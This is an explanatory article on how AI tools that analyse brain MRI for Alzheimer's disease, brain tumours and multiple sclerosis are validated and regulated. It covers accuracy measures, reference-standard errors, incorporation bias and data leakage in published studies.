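# Clinical Validation and Regulation of AI Tools that Diagnose Neurological Disease from Brain MRI

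## What do these tools do, and what has to be shown before they are used?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses strong magnets and radio waves to make images of the brain's soft tissue. Companies now sell software that analyses these scans using machine learning, which finds patterns in many example scans instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use it in the care of people with Alzheimer's disease, brain tumours, multiple sclerosis and some related conditions. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all treat such software as a medical device, so its maker needs evidence before selling it. Clinical validation means gathering that evidence on real patients.

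Calloni, Diena and colleagues (2026), in *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia*, studied 133 patients at a hospital in Milan. The hospital sends an anonymised copy of each scan to Quantib ND, a commercial program that outlines the whole brain, its lobes and the hippocampus (a small structure deep in the temporal lobe on which memory depends) and calculates their volumes. The doctor gets back a table that lists each region's volume in cubic centimetres, its share of the space inside the skull, and its percentile relative to people of the same age and sex. Any region below the fifth percentile appears in red.

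The report does not give a diagnosis, and a red row is easy to over-interpret. By definition, one person in twenty in the comparison group falls below the fifth percentile for any given region. Because the report covers many regions, more than one in twenty of them will have at least one red row. The neurologist still has to weigh the report against memory tests, the patient's history and other clinical findings.

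### What MRI shows in the three diseases

Alzheimer's disease kills nerve cells, which shrinks the tissue that held them. The shrinkage tends to show early in the hippocampus and the cortex around it. *Quantitative MRI in Neuroimaging* (2025) gives a hippocampal volume under 3.0 cubic centimetres as a known marker of the disease, and treats a volume more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average as abnormal. That is about the seventh percentile, so a patient can be abnormal by this convention and normal on the Milan report. Doctors also judge shrinkage by eye, using rating scales. *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2025) describes these scales as thoroughly validated but subjective, since they depend on the reader's experience and need different cut-offs at different ages. Shrinkage is indirect evidence of Alzheimer's, because brains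 also shrink in healthy ageing and a structural scan does not show the amyloid and tau proteins that define the disease biologically. This is one reason diagnostic criteria draw on other tests.

A brain tumour appears on MRI as a mass of abnormal tissue that often pushes aside its surroundings and often brightens after an injection of contrast agent. The radiologist wants to know where it is, how big it is and whether it has grown. The scan gives clues to the type of tumour, but doctors usually need a tissue sample to confirm it.

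In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres and leaves patches of injury, called lesions, in the white matter (the brain's wiring). Lesions appear as bright spots on T2-weighted images, which are made with a scan setting sensitive to water. Falet, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *The role of AI for MRI-analysis in multiple sclerosis*, report that no MRI marker yet predicts long-term disability well, but that new or growing lesions correlate strongly with relapses. Neurologists therefore want to compare lesions from one scan to the next. Doing that by hand is slow, and two readers often disagree.

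### Five kinds of tool

The evidence a tool needs depends mostly on what it reports to the doctor. Some tools measure brain volumes or mark lesions, while others prioritize urgent scans, name a disease or predict its course. Regulators judge each tool against its intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the tool does and for which patients and users.

Quantib ND and QP-Brain both measure brain volumes. According to its indications filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), QP-Brain labels brain structures, measures them and compares the results with reference percentiles to support trained clinicians.

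Lesion-marking tools outline each abnormal patch and report its size. The *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology* (2026) describe commercial products that annotate multiple sclerosis lesions, give their number or volume, and flag new ones at follow-up. For tumours, *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* (2026) tested DeepBT Detector-Plus, which locates lesions and drafts contours for a doctor to correct before radiotherapy. The indications for a lesion-marking tool can be narrower than its output suggests. Those for one product, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *GBrain MRI*, cover outlining and measuring bright patches but exclude diagnosing any disease and even detecting the patches, which remains the doctor's job.

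Sorting tools, also called triage tools, check each scan as it arrives and move suspected emergencies to the front of the radiologist's queue. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (2026) gives the examples of bleeding inside the skull and clots in the lungs, both seen on computed tomography (CT), an X-ray technique. The main claim for these tools is that the radiologist reads urgent scans sooner, since the radiologist would have read them eventually anyway.

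A tool that names a disease is a classifier, software that assigns a scan to a category, usually with a score. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised neuropacs, which analyses diffusion MRI (a scan of how water moves through tissue) in people aged 40 and over. It helps specialists tell Parkinson's disease from two conditions that resemble it, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy. Doctors must first rule out every other cause of the symptoms, and they may not base treatment on the output alone.

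Prediction tools estimate what will happen to a patient. BrainSee, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, is for people aged 55 to 95 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a memory loss that does not yet disrupt daily life. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, the software combines age, sex, cognitive test scores and brain volumes into a score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means the patient resembles people who went on to develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. BrainSee and Quantib ND both start from brain volumes, but they need quite different evidence because BrainSee makes a prediction. In Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, the neurologist Nick Fox wondered how much of the prediction rests on hippocampal shrinkage alone. That is a fair question about any tool that builds a new score from a familiar measurement.

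Most AI tools on the market for brain MRI measure volumes or mark lesions. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. Among those for brain MRI, Morph, Neurophet AQUA and ANDI measure brain structures, and DeepBT Detector-Plus outlines tumours. Only neuropacs identifies a disease, and it needed a new regulatory category. The European market looks similar, though some products come closer to diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) describes mdbrain, which is already in clinical use, as helping to distinguish types of brain tumour.

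Hospitals that buy a product will mostly get software that measures the hippocampus, but readers of research papers will expect software that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease because so many papers report classifiers. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, found that many of the high-accuracy classification studies used old scans from a single dataset and never tested the model elsewhere.

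### How to read an accuracy figure

In a hypothetical example, a classifier analyzes brain scans from 200 people, 50 of whom have the disease according to the reference standard, the best available diagnosis.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool positive | 40 (true positives, TP) | 15 (false positives, FP) | 55 |
| Tool negative | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 135 (true negatives, TN) | 145 |
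| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 135/150 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the chance that a positive result is right: TP / (TP + FP) = 40/55 = 73%.
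- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the chance that a negative result is right: TN / (TN + FN) = 135/145 = 93%.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how a tool performs on people whose diagnosis is known. A doctor who has the tool's result but not the diagnosis needs the predictive values, which depend on how common the disease is among those tested. Here, accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 175/200 or 88%. It is a poor guide because a tool that called everybody healthy would still get 75%.

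All of these figures depend on a cut-off. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a result counts as positive. If the maker lowers the cut-off so that the tool flags 45 of the 50 people with the disease but also 30 of the 150 without it, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, even though the software is no better or worse at telling the groups apart.

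The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool's scores separate people with the disease from people without it, across all cut-offs. In a test of 50 people with the disease and 150 without, there are 7,500 ways to pair one person from each group. If the person with the disease has the higher score in 6,900 of these pairs, the AUC is 6,900/7,500 = 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A tool can have a high AUC and a badly chosen cut-off, so a doctor also needs to know the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the product uses.

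In the Milan study, two neuroradiologists rated the 133 scans by eye without knowing the diagnosis. Separately, the researchers counted volumes below the fifth percentile on Quantib ND as a positive result. The reference standard was the memory clinic's final diagnosis.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroradiologist, 2 years' experience | 77% | 51% | 82% | 45% |
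| Neuroradiologist, 10 years' experience | 79% | 62% | 86% | 51% |
| Quantib ND | 56% | 74% | 86% | 37% |

The software matches the more experienced doctor on PPV, but it missed about 43 of the 98 people with dementia. Its NPV was 37%, so most patients with a clean report had dementia. Its accuracy was 61%, against 71% and 75% for the doctors, a statistically significant gap. The advantage in specificity is much less certain, because only 35 people did not have dementia and the margins of error overlap widely. The study also used a single scanner, and the people without dementia were about seven years younger on average.

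The researchers turned Quantib ND, a measuring tool, into a yes-or-no test, and the doctors worked without it, so it would be unfair to read this result as the tool failing at its intended use. Finding out how well a neuroradiologist does with its report would take a different experiment.

### The ladder of evidence

Researchers in diagnostic imaging have sorted such experiments into levels since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury published a hierarchy for judging what a scan contributes to a patient's care. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* (2021) applied it to AI. In a version with five rungs:

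| Rung | What a study has to show | Typical measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The software works technically | Same result on repeat runs, error rate |
| 2 | It agrees with the reference standard | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3 | It improves doctors' readings | Doctors' accuracy with and without the tool |
| 4 | It changes care | Different treatment or follow-up |
| 5 | It helps patients | Survival, disability, quality of life |

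A tool that succeeds at one stage of evaluation may fail at the next. An accurate tool adds nothing if doctors already find the same abnormalities without it, and a more accurate diagnosis may not change treatment. Stroke care, where these tools have progressed furthest, has examples of both success and failure. Zahran and colleagues describe a randomised trial at four centres, with 243 patients who had clots removed from brain arteries. Software that detected the blockage on CT and alerted the team cut the time to the procedure by 11 minutes, but the trial did not establish that patients recovered better. A different tool, for sorting scans with bleeding in the skull, did not speed up radiologists' reports.

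Most products have no published evidence above the lower rungs. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for published papers on 173 radiology AI products with the CE mark, which allows a device onto the European market. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, evidence only on rungs 1 and 2 for 35%, and evidence on higher rungs for 31%. Neuroimaging was the largest group, and most of its products had low-level evidence or none. Antonissen and colleagues suggest that volume measurement is poorly suited to trials with patient outcomes, which is plausible because several decisions separate a hippocampal percentile from any effect a patient would notice. Their search ended in March 2023, so the evidence may have improved since.

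The people who decide whether a tool gets used ask for evidence from different rungs. Regulators concentrate on the first two. The FDA's order for neuropacs requires proof of accuracy and reproducibility against a clinically relevant reference standard, but not evidence that patients do better. For some devices the agency also asks for evidence from rung 3. Innolitics notes that the maker of a burn-assessment tool authorised in the same quarter had to show that users characterised burns better with it than without it.

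Clinicians care more about rungs 3 and 4 because they have to decide when to rely on the output. Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026) reports that a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's specialists conditionally supported using software to detect ARIA, the brain swelling and small bleeds that anti-amyloid drugs can cause.

Payers, who look for rungs 4 and 5, have been the hardest to satisfy. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, leaves many payment decisions to regional contractors. On 19 January 2026 the contractor for Ohio and Kentucky, CGS, stopped paying separately for automated measurement of brain MRI, though it still pays for the scan. Discoveries in Health Policy's *MAC Issues LCD on Automated Detection of Brain MRI's* (2025) quotes the reasoning: there is no agreed standard for normal brain volume, each company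 keeps its own reference data, and the training data lack diversity in age, gender and ethnicity. CGS found too little evidence of either clinical utility or validity. Radiology Business' *Medicare contractor proposes denying coverage for AI-based brain MRI technology* reported that a second contractor proposed the same policy for ten more states on 22 January.

The products these policies name, including NeuroQuant and icobrain, all have FDA clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *NGS opens comment period for brain MRI AI noncoverage policy* (2026). The FDA cleared most of them as tools for measuring volume, but the contractors were asking whether a small difference in volume reflects disease or ordinary ageing. Private insurers may be more willing to cover this kind of analysis. Icometrix, which makes icobrain, estimates that more than 30 US insurers have processed claims for it, though insurers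 can process a claim without paying it.

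## What counts as the right diagnosis when a tool is tested?

The Milan study treated the memory clinic's final diagnosis as correct for every patient. If the clinic wrongly decided that somebody had dementia, a normal Quantib ND report on that person counted as a miss. Every accuracy figure depends on its reference standard in this way, and the weaknesses of that standard differ between diseases. Pathologists can confirm Alzheimer's disease by examining the brain, but only after death. Surgeons can take tissue from a living patient's brain tumour, though not every patient has the operation. No laboratory test confirms multiple sclerosis, so neurologists diagnose it using a set of rules, several of which concern the MRI scan itself.

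### Alzheimer's disease: symptoms or proteins

In 1984 a US working group published the NINCDS-ADRDA criteria. A doctor could call Alzheimer's disease "probable" when the symptoms were typical and "possible" when they were unusual but nothing else explained them. A "definite" diagnosis required brain tissue, which nearly always meant an autopsy. According to the review *Alzheimer's disease*, doctors used scans mainly to rule out other causes. *Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* adds that doctors often dropped the qualifier and diagnosed the disease from symptoms alone.

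The US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association (NIA-AA) updated the criteria in 2011. *The diagnosis of dementia due to Alzheimer's disease* (McKhann, Knopman and colleagues, 2011) covered the dementia stage. Diagnosis still relied mainly on symptoms. In the typical form, memory gets steadily worse and at least one other mental ability declines. The main addition was a role for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the disease process, such as protein levels in spinal fluid.

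Testing an MRI classifier against either set of criteria can show that it reaches the same conclusion as doctors, which could be useful where specialists are scarce. That agreement does not establish that a patient has the amyloid plaques and tau tangles of Alzheimer's disease, because many people with the clinical diagnosis do not have them. *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30% of participants in early trials of anti-amyloid drugs, who were recruited by clinical diagnosis, had normal amyloid scans.

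Partly for this reason, the Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria, by Jack and colleagues, define the disease by its proteins, whether or not the person has symptoms. One abnormal "Core 1" test is enough for a diagnosis. The accepted tests are amyloid PET (a scan with a radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques), certain protein ratios in spinal fluid, and blood tests with at least 90% accuracy. Some blood tests for p-tau217, an altered form of tau, reach that accuracy, but other blood tests do not. No blood test had regulatory approval when the criteria came out; the FDA cleared the first in May 2025.

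*Using cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers to diagnose Alzheimer's disease* explains that the earlier NIA-AA framework included brain shrinkage on MRI as one of three kinds of evidence, alongside amyloid and tau. The 2024 criteria class shrinkage as a non-specific marker because other brain diseases cause it too. Under these criteria, an MRI classifier cannot diagnose Alzheimer's disease, however well it performs, and can only predict what a PET scan or blood test would find. That prediction might still help a clinic decide whom to test, since most patients with memory problems have an MRI anyway.

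Manufacturers validated amyloid PET against autopsy and then validated spinal fluid tests against amyloid PET, so a classifier tested against spinal fluid is linked to autopsy only through two earlier validations. PET also misses sparse plaques. Some critics object that pathologists require tangles as well as plaques to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, while amyloid PET detects only plaques. Jack and colleagues reply that over 90% of people with enough plaques to show on PET also have enough tangles. This supports the diagnosis in people who test positive, but it does not help with the mild cases that PET misses.

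The International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists, rejects the purely biological definition. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (2024), it argues that most people with normal memory and an abnormal biomarker will not develop symptoms soon, and that doctors should describe them as at risk. *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD* (Villain, 2025) puts the risk of progression at 5–31% for people with amyloid alone, but calls the outlook "near-deterministic" once tau has also spread through the cortex. Jack and colleagues accept that many people with the early disease will never develop symptoms, but attribute this to death from other causes. They note that 95% of people with Down syndrome, who develop the disease much younger, get dementia.

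The Working Group and the Alzheimer's Association mostly agree about patients with symptoms. *Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* notes that both count mild cognitive impairment with abnormal biomarkers as symptomatic Alzheimer's disease. For a classifier, their disagreement therefore mainly affects who counts as healthy in the comparison group. Suppose researchers scan 100 volunteers with normal memory, 25 of whom have amyloid but no tau, and the tool flags ten people, including eight of those 25. By the Working Group's definition, all 100 are healthy and specificity is 90%. By the Alzheimer's Association's definition, only 75 are healthy, so specificity is 97%, but the tool has missed 17 cases.

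### How often autopsy confirms the clinical diagnosis

Pathologists grade Alzheimer's disease by how dense the plaques are and how far the tangles have spread through the brain (Braak stages I to VI). They still have to choose a threshold for diagnosis, because many old people have some of both.

Beach, Monsell and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, compared diagnoses made at US specialist centres with autopsy results for 919 people who had died with dementia. Across two levels of clinical certainty and four autopsy thresholds, sensitivity ranged from 71% to 87% and specificity from 44% to 71%. Including "possible" cases raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Among the people whose doctors had diagnosed some other dementia, 39% had at least the minimum level of Alzheimer's changes at autopsy.

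A larger and more recent study, *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia* (Trudel, Therriault and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It used 6,363 autopsies from the same national database, including those of 4,557 people diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's dementia. Autopsy confirmed between 58% and 80% of these diagnoses, depending on the threshold. Mistakes were much more common when symptoms had begun late in life (24%) than early (7%). The last clinic visit was on average 22 months before death, so some of the disagreement may reflect changes that developed in between.

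Many brains also have more than one disease. In *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, 132 of 287 people with dementia had Alzheimer's disease at autopsy, and 61 of those 132 also had another disease, most often vascular damage. A classifier that can only answer "Alzheimer's" or "not Alzheimer's" will be partly wrong about such a person either way.

### What a perfect tool would score

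Errors in the reference standard count against the tool. Suppose 1,000 people attend a memory clinic, 60% of them truly have Alzheimer's disease, and the clinic's diagnosis has 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Truly has Alzheimer's | Truly does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic says Alzheimer's | 510 | 120 | 630 |
| Clinic says not | 90 | 280 | 370 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

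Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a perfect tool flags exactly those 600. Researchers who have only the clinic's diagnoses to compare it with will find that it flagged 510 of the 630 people diagnosed with the disease and cleared 280 of the 370 others. They will report a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 76%, although the tool made no mistakes.

A perfect tool's apparent sensitivity equals the PPV of the reference diagnosis, and its apparent specificity equals the NPV, so both change with how common the disease is. If only 30% of the same clinic's patients had Alzheimer's, the perfect tool would appear to have 55% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

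The assumed 85% and 70% are somewhat generous, since none of the eight combinations that Beach and colleagues tried reaches both. Their paper, *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, reports raw counts, so the calculation can be redone with real patients. It also gives medians of 87% and 58% for 25 earlier studies. The table uses their most lenient autopsy threshold. It also includes 455 brains from a Munich brain bank, which Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) compared with the diagnoses of German hospitals in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*.

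| Reference diagnosis | Share with the disease | Its sensitivity / specificity | What a perfect tool would appear to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 60% | 85.0% / 70.0% | 81.0% / 75.7% |
| Beach and colleagues, "probable" only | 67% | 70.9% / 70.8% | 83.3% / 54.2% |
| Beach and colleagues, "probable" or "possible" | 67% | 82.7% / 54.5% | 78.9% / 60.5% |
| Vöglein and colleagues | 29% | 77.3% / 89.5% | 75.0% / 90.6% |
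| Hypothetical blood test, right 90% of the time in both groups | 60% | 90.0% / 90.0% | 93.1% / 85.7% |

The design of the Munich study probably explains a good part of why its specificity was much higher than the American one. The comparison group included Huntington's disease and motor neuron disease, which rarely resemble Alzheimer's, and left out vascular dementia, which often does. When a patient's hospitals had disagreed, the researchers also used the correct diagnosis if any of them had made it.

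Errors in the reference standard can make a tool look better than it is, as well as worse. In the example, a tool that copied the clinic's diagnoses, mistakes included, would score 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, although its real figures were 85% and 70%. A better tool, with 90% for both and errors unrelated to the clinic's, would appear to have about 75% sensitivity and 71% specificity. A study using the clinic's diagnoses as the reference standard would therefore rank the worse tool first.

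Tools and clinicians probably make some of the same errors. Trudel and colleagues found that 31% of the late-onset patients with a mistaken Alzheimer's diagnosis had LATE, a different protein disease that affects the same part of the brain as early-stage Alzheimer's. Such a patient has poor memory and may well have a small hippocampus, so the neurologist and the MRI classifier can both mistake LATE for Alzheimer's, and the study counts the tool's answer as correct. If a tool scores well above 81% and 76% against ordinary clinical diagnosis, the researchers may have picked unusually clear cases, or the tool may have learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

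The best remedy is to check at least some patients' diagnoses against autopsy, as neuropacs's developers did. Prediction tools are also complicated to test because the reference diagnosis may come long after the scan, up to five years later for BrainSee.

### Brain tumours: the answer is partly genetic

Radiologists can often use MRI to tell a glioma, which grows within the brain, from a meningioma, which grows from the brain's lining. They are much less able to identify the type of glioma from MRI, because the World Health Organization's 2021 classification defines the types partly by their genes.

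Pathologists classify gliomas that spread diffusely through an adult's brain by first testing for a mutation in one of the IDH genes. If the mutation is present, they then test whether the tumour cells have lost one arm each of chromosomes 1 and 19 (1p/19q codeletion). A tumour with both changes is an oligodendroglioma, and one with only the IDH mutation is an astrocytoma. A tumour without the IDH mutation is usually a glioblastoma, the most aggressive of the three, if it also has certain features under the microscope or certain other genetic changes.

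Genetic findings can overrule a tumour's appearance. A glioma that looks slow-growing under the microscope still counts as a glioblastoma if it lacks the IDH mutation and has, for example, many extra copies of the EGFR gene. On MRI, the tumour may lack the bright rim around a dead centre that radiologists associate with glioblastoma. MRI does give some clues to a tumour's genetics. Astrocytomas with the IDH mutation sometimes look uniformly bright on one type of image and mostly dark on another, which few other gliomas do. But many of these astrocytomas lack the sign, so its absence is only weak evidence against the mutation.

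A tool that identifies a glioma's type from MRI is predicting a laboratory result, and only that result can show whether the tool was right. A study that takes its labels from radiology reports measures agreement with radiologists. Before 2021, pathologists used the name glioblastoma for some IDH-mutant tumours that are now classed as grade 4 astrocytomas, so a tool trained on old tissue labels may learn outdated categories. A needle biopsy can also mislead, because it samples only a small part of a tumour that may vary from place to place.

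Selection bias is harder to correct because laboratory results on tumour tissue exist only for patients who had surgery or a biopsy. Doctors tend not to operate or take a biopsy when a tumour is small, looks harmless or lies somewhere dangerous. A study that requires tissue therefore leaves out the patients for whom a diagnosis from MRI would be most valuable.

Studies of tumour classification often avoid these problems by testing an easier task. Zahran and colleagues cite a comparison of ten neural networks on 3,064 public MRI images, in which the best reached 96.7% accuracy. Each image is labelled glioma, meningioma or pituitary tumour. The glioma label covers all the types that the 2021 classification separates, so even a network that labelled every image correctly would not identify which type a patient has.

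### Multiple sclerosis: the scan is part of the diagnosis

Neurologists diagnose multiple sclerosis with the McDonald criteria, which have used MRI in every version. *Diagnosis of multiple sclerosis* (Montalban, Lebrun-Frenay and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, known as the 2024 revision. The basic idea is that the disease damages several parts of the nervous system ("dissemination in space") at different times ("dissemination in time"), and that nothing else explains the findings better. A second attack or a new lesion on a later scan can show dissemination in time.

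Under the revision, lesions count in five places: around the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, in or next to the cortex, in the brainstem or cerebellum, in the spinal cord and, for the first time, in the optic nerve. For a patient with typical symptoms, the other evidence required depends on how many of these places have lesions.

| Places with typical lesions | What else the neurologist needs |
| --- | --- |
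| Four or five | Nothing further |
| Two or three | Dissemination in time, or signs of immune activity in the spinal fluid, or the central vein sign |
| One | The central vein sign or a paramagnetic rim lesion, and also either dissemination in time or a positive spinal fluid test |

The central vein sign is a thin dark line through the middle of a lesion. Damage in multiple sclerosis forms around small veins, so the sign helps distinguish the disease from spots caused by ageing blood vessels. Radiologists look for six lesions with the sign or, in patients with fewer than ten lesions, for the sign in a majority of them. A paramagnetic rim lesion has a dark edge of iron-filled immune cells, which indicates long-lasting inflammation. Detecting either feature requires susceptibility-weighted imaging, a scan setting that picks up iron and the oxygen-poor blood in veins. In one seven-centre study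 that Montalban and colleagues cite, the presence of at least one rim lesion had a specificity of 99.7% but a sensitivity of only 24%. Finding a rim lesion is therefore strong evidence of multiple sclerosis, but most patients with the disease had none, so their absence does little to rule it out.

Even these signs depend partly on convention. The *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology* point out that a rim must appear on two neighbouring slices, and that international recommendations allow slices of either 0.5 or 3 millimetres. A thin rim could therefore meet the criterion at one hospital but not at another. The German panel also left the necessary scan out of its routine protocol, because only some patients need it and reading it takes time and training. Hospitals applying the same criteria may therefore have different evidence to work from.

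The 2024 McDonald criteria change who counts as having multiple sclerosis. Brownlee, Maccarrone and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the 2024 McDonald Criteria*, studied 274 people with suspected multiple sclerosis at two London hospitals, after excluding 73 who turned out to have another condition. At the first work-up, 172 people met the 2017 criteria and 220 met the 2024 criteria. Measured against the 2017 diagnosis at the last follow-up, the 2024 criteria had 93% sensitivity and 58% specificity. Many of the apparent false positives may have had early disease that the 2017 criteria could not yet confirm, and follow-up averaged only 15 months. A tool that finds those same patients would look inaccurate against 2017 labels but accurate against 2024 labels.

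### When a tool is marked against itself

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test under study, or the information behind it, helps to determine the reference diagnosis. Studies of multiple sclerosis are especially prone to it. If a tool finds lesions in four places and reports multiple sclerosis, a neurologist who sees the same lesions on the same scan can make the diagnosis under the 2024 criteria without another test. The two then agree largely because they used the same evidence in the same way. The problem is worse if the neurologist also saw the tool's report before deciding.

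Such agreement can hide mistakes. Two of the 73 people whom Brownlee and colleagues set aside had lesions that could have satisfied either version of the criteria. One had several gliomas and the other had neuromyelitis optica, a different immune disease. Their neurologists noticed warning signs that pointed away from multiple sclerosis. A tool that only counts and locates lesions would have misdiagnosed both, but its answers would have counted as correct under a reference standard based on the scan alone.

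The date of the labels matters because diagnostic criteria change. Zahran and colleagues describe a study that used the central vein sign, rim lesions and cortical lesions to separate multiple sclerosis from its mimics. On two outside groups of patients, a simplified model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 97% and 93%. The 2017 criteria included cortical lesions but not vein or rim signs, so the vein and rim signs are reasonably independent evidence for diagnoses made under those criteria. Repeating the study on patients whose neurologists had used the vein sign to reach the diagnosis would give a less informative result, and quite possibly a higher score.

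Researchers can reduce the bias by taking the reference diagnosis from evidence the tool does not use, such as spinal fluid, further attacks or the patient's later course. However, when Brownlee and colleagues used new lesions during follow-up as the reference instead of the 2017 diagnosis, the specificity of the 2024 criteria fell to about 21%. Many people with multiple sclerosis develop no new lesions within 15 months, particularly on treatment, so that standard would make a good tool look less accurate than it is.

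Alzheimer's studies have a milder version of the problem. Clinicians have commonly used structural MRI alongside symptoms to diagnose probable Alzheimer's disease, so the brain shrinkage a classifier detects may have influenced the diagnosis it is tested against. Using amyloid PET or autopsy as the reference standard avoids this, because neither relies on the MRI.

### When experts supply the answer

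For tools that outline lesions or tumours, the usual reference standard is an outline drawn by a person. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, list variation between annotators among the main limitations of imaging data in this field. The German guidelines report particularly high disagreement about lesions in the cortex.

Raw agreement can overstate how well two readers agree, because they would agree on some scans by chance. Suppose two radiologists sort the same scans into normal and abnormal, each calls a quarter of them abnormal, and they agree on 85%. If they guessed at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (85 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0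 is the agreement expected by chance.

Outlines are usually compared using the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The same small difference in position lowers the score more for small lesions. If two readers draw the same cube, 10 millimetres on each side, but one places it a millimetre to the left, the Dice score is 0.90. With a 3-millimetre cube, the same shift gives 0.67. A tool's average score therefore depends partly on the size of the lesions in the test set. The score also needs to be compared with how well experts match each other. If two neuroradiologists typically score 0.70 against one another, a tool that scores 0.70 against one of them agrees with that reader about as well as a colleague would.

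To improve on a single reader's opinion, researchers may take a majority vote among several readers, ask a senior reader to settle disputes, or have the group discuss each case until it agrees. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. In practice the mistakes are often related, because a blurred scan misleads every reader and colleagues from one department share habits. Discussion also risks letting the most senior person's view prevail. A consensus of radiologists also cannot recover information that the scan lacks, such as the chromosome test result needed to confirm that a glioma is an oligodendroglioma.

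How the experts produced their outlines also matters. Correcting a draft is faster than starting from a blank scan, so software such as DeepBT Detector-Plus drafts tumour contours for experts to correct. If researchers then use the corrected drafts as the reference standard for the same software, every doubtful edge that the expert left alone counts as agreement. This is another form of incorporation bias, and readers can detect it only if the paper reports whether the experts saw the tool's output before they drew.

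## Why do published accuracies above 95% often fail in new hospitals?

Even a study with a reliable reference standard can report an accuracy that the tool does not reach at other hospitals. Developers usually collect one set of scans, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. A new hospital has different patients and scanners, so some loss of accuracy is expected. Often, though, the published figure was too high from the start because something about the collected scans made the test easier than diagnosing a new patient.

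### The same patient in training and testing

Data leakage, in which information about the test patients reaches the classifier during training, can be the most serious problem. A brain MRI is a stack of images called slices, and many researchers train on single slices because each patient then supplies dozens of examples. If they mix all the patients' slices before setting some aside for testing, almost every test slice has close neighbours from the same brain in the training set. The classifier can then recognise the brain and repeat its diagnosis from the training data, which doesn't help it diagnose new patients.

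In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues trained three neural networks to distinguish 100 people with Alzheimer's disease from 100 healthy people, using scans from the public OASIS collection. The networks were right 66–69% of the time when all of a person's slices were in either the training set or the test set. When the researchers shuffled the slices, so that one person's slices could be in both sets, accuracy rose to 94–99%.

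They then gave each of the 200 people a random label, "Alzheimer's" or "healthy". A new person's scan can't predict a random label, and the networks scored about 50% with the split by person. With shuffled slices the networks scored 94–96%, which they could only have done by recognising individual people.

Leakage also hid cases where the networks failed completely. On scans of people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, they did no better than guessing when the data were split by person, but scored 94–96% when the data were split by slice. Small datasets gave the largest gaps. With only 34 people from OASIS, accuracy was 54–57% with the split by person and 99% with the split by slice. The networks had fitted their training scans almost perfectly, so more careful training might have raised the lower figures somewhat, but it would not change the random-label result.

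Other errors leak information too. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, list three besides the wrong split:

- Researchers make altered copies of the images (rotated ones, for example) before splitting, so versions of one image land on both sides.
- They start from a network that has already seen some of the test patients in a different task.
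- They use the test set to choose the network's settings, so it no longer provides an independent check.

Wen and colleagues examined 32 studies that used neural networks to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI. They found clear leakage in six and could not rule it out in ten more. One of those ten had reported 99% accuracy, but two other teams ran its published code and got 82%.

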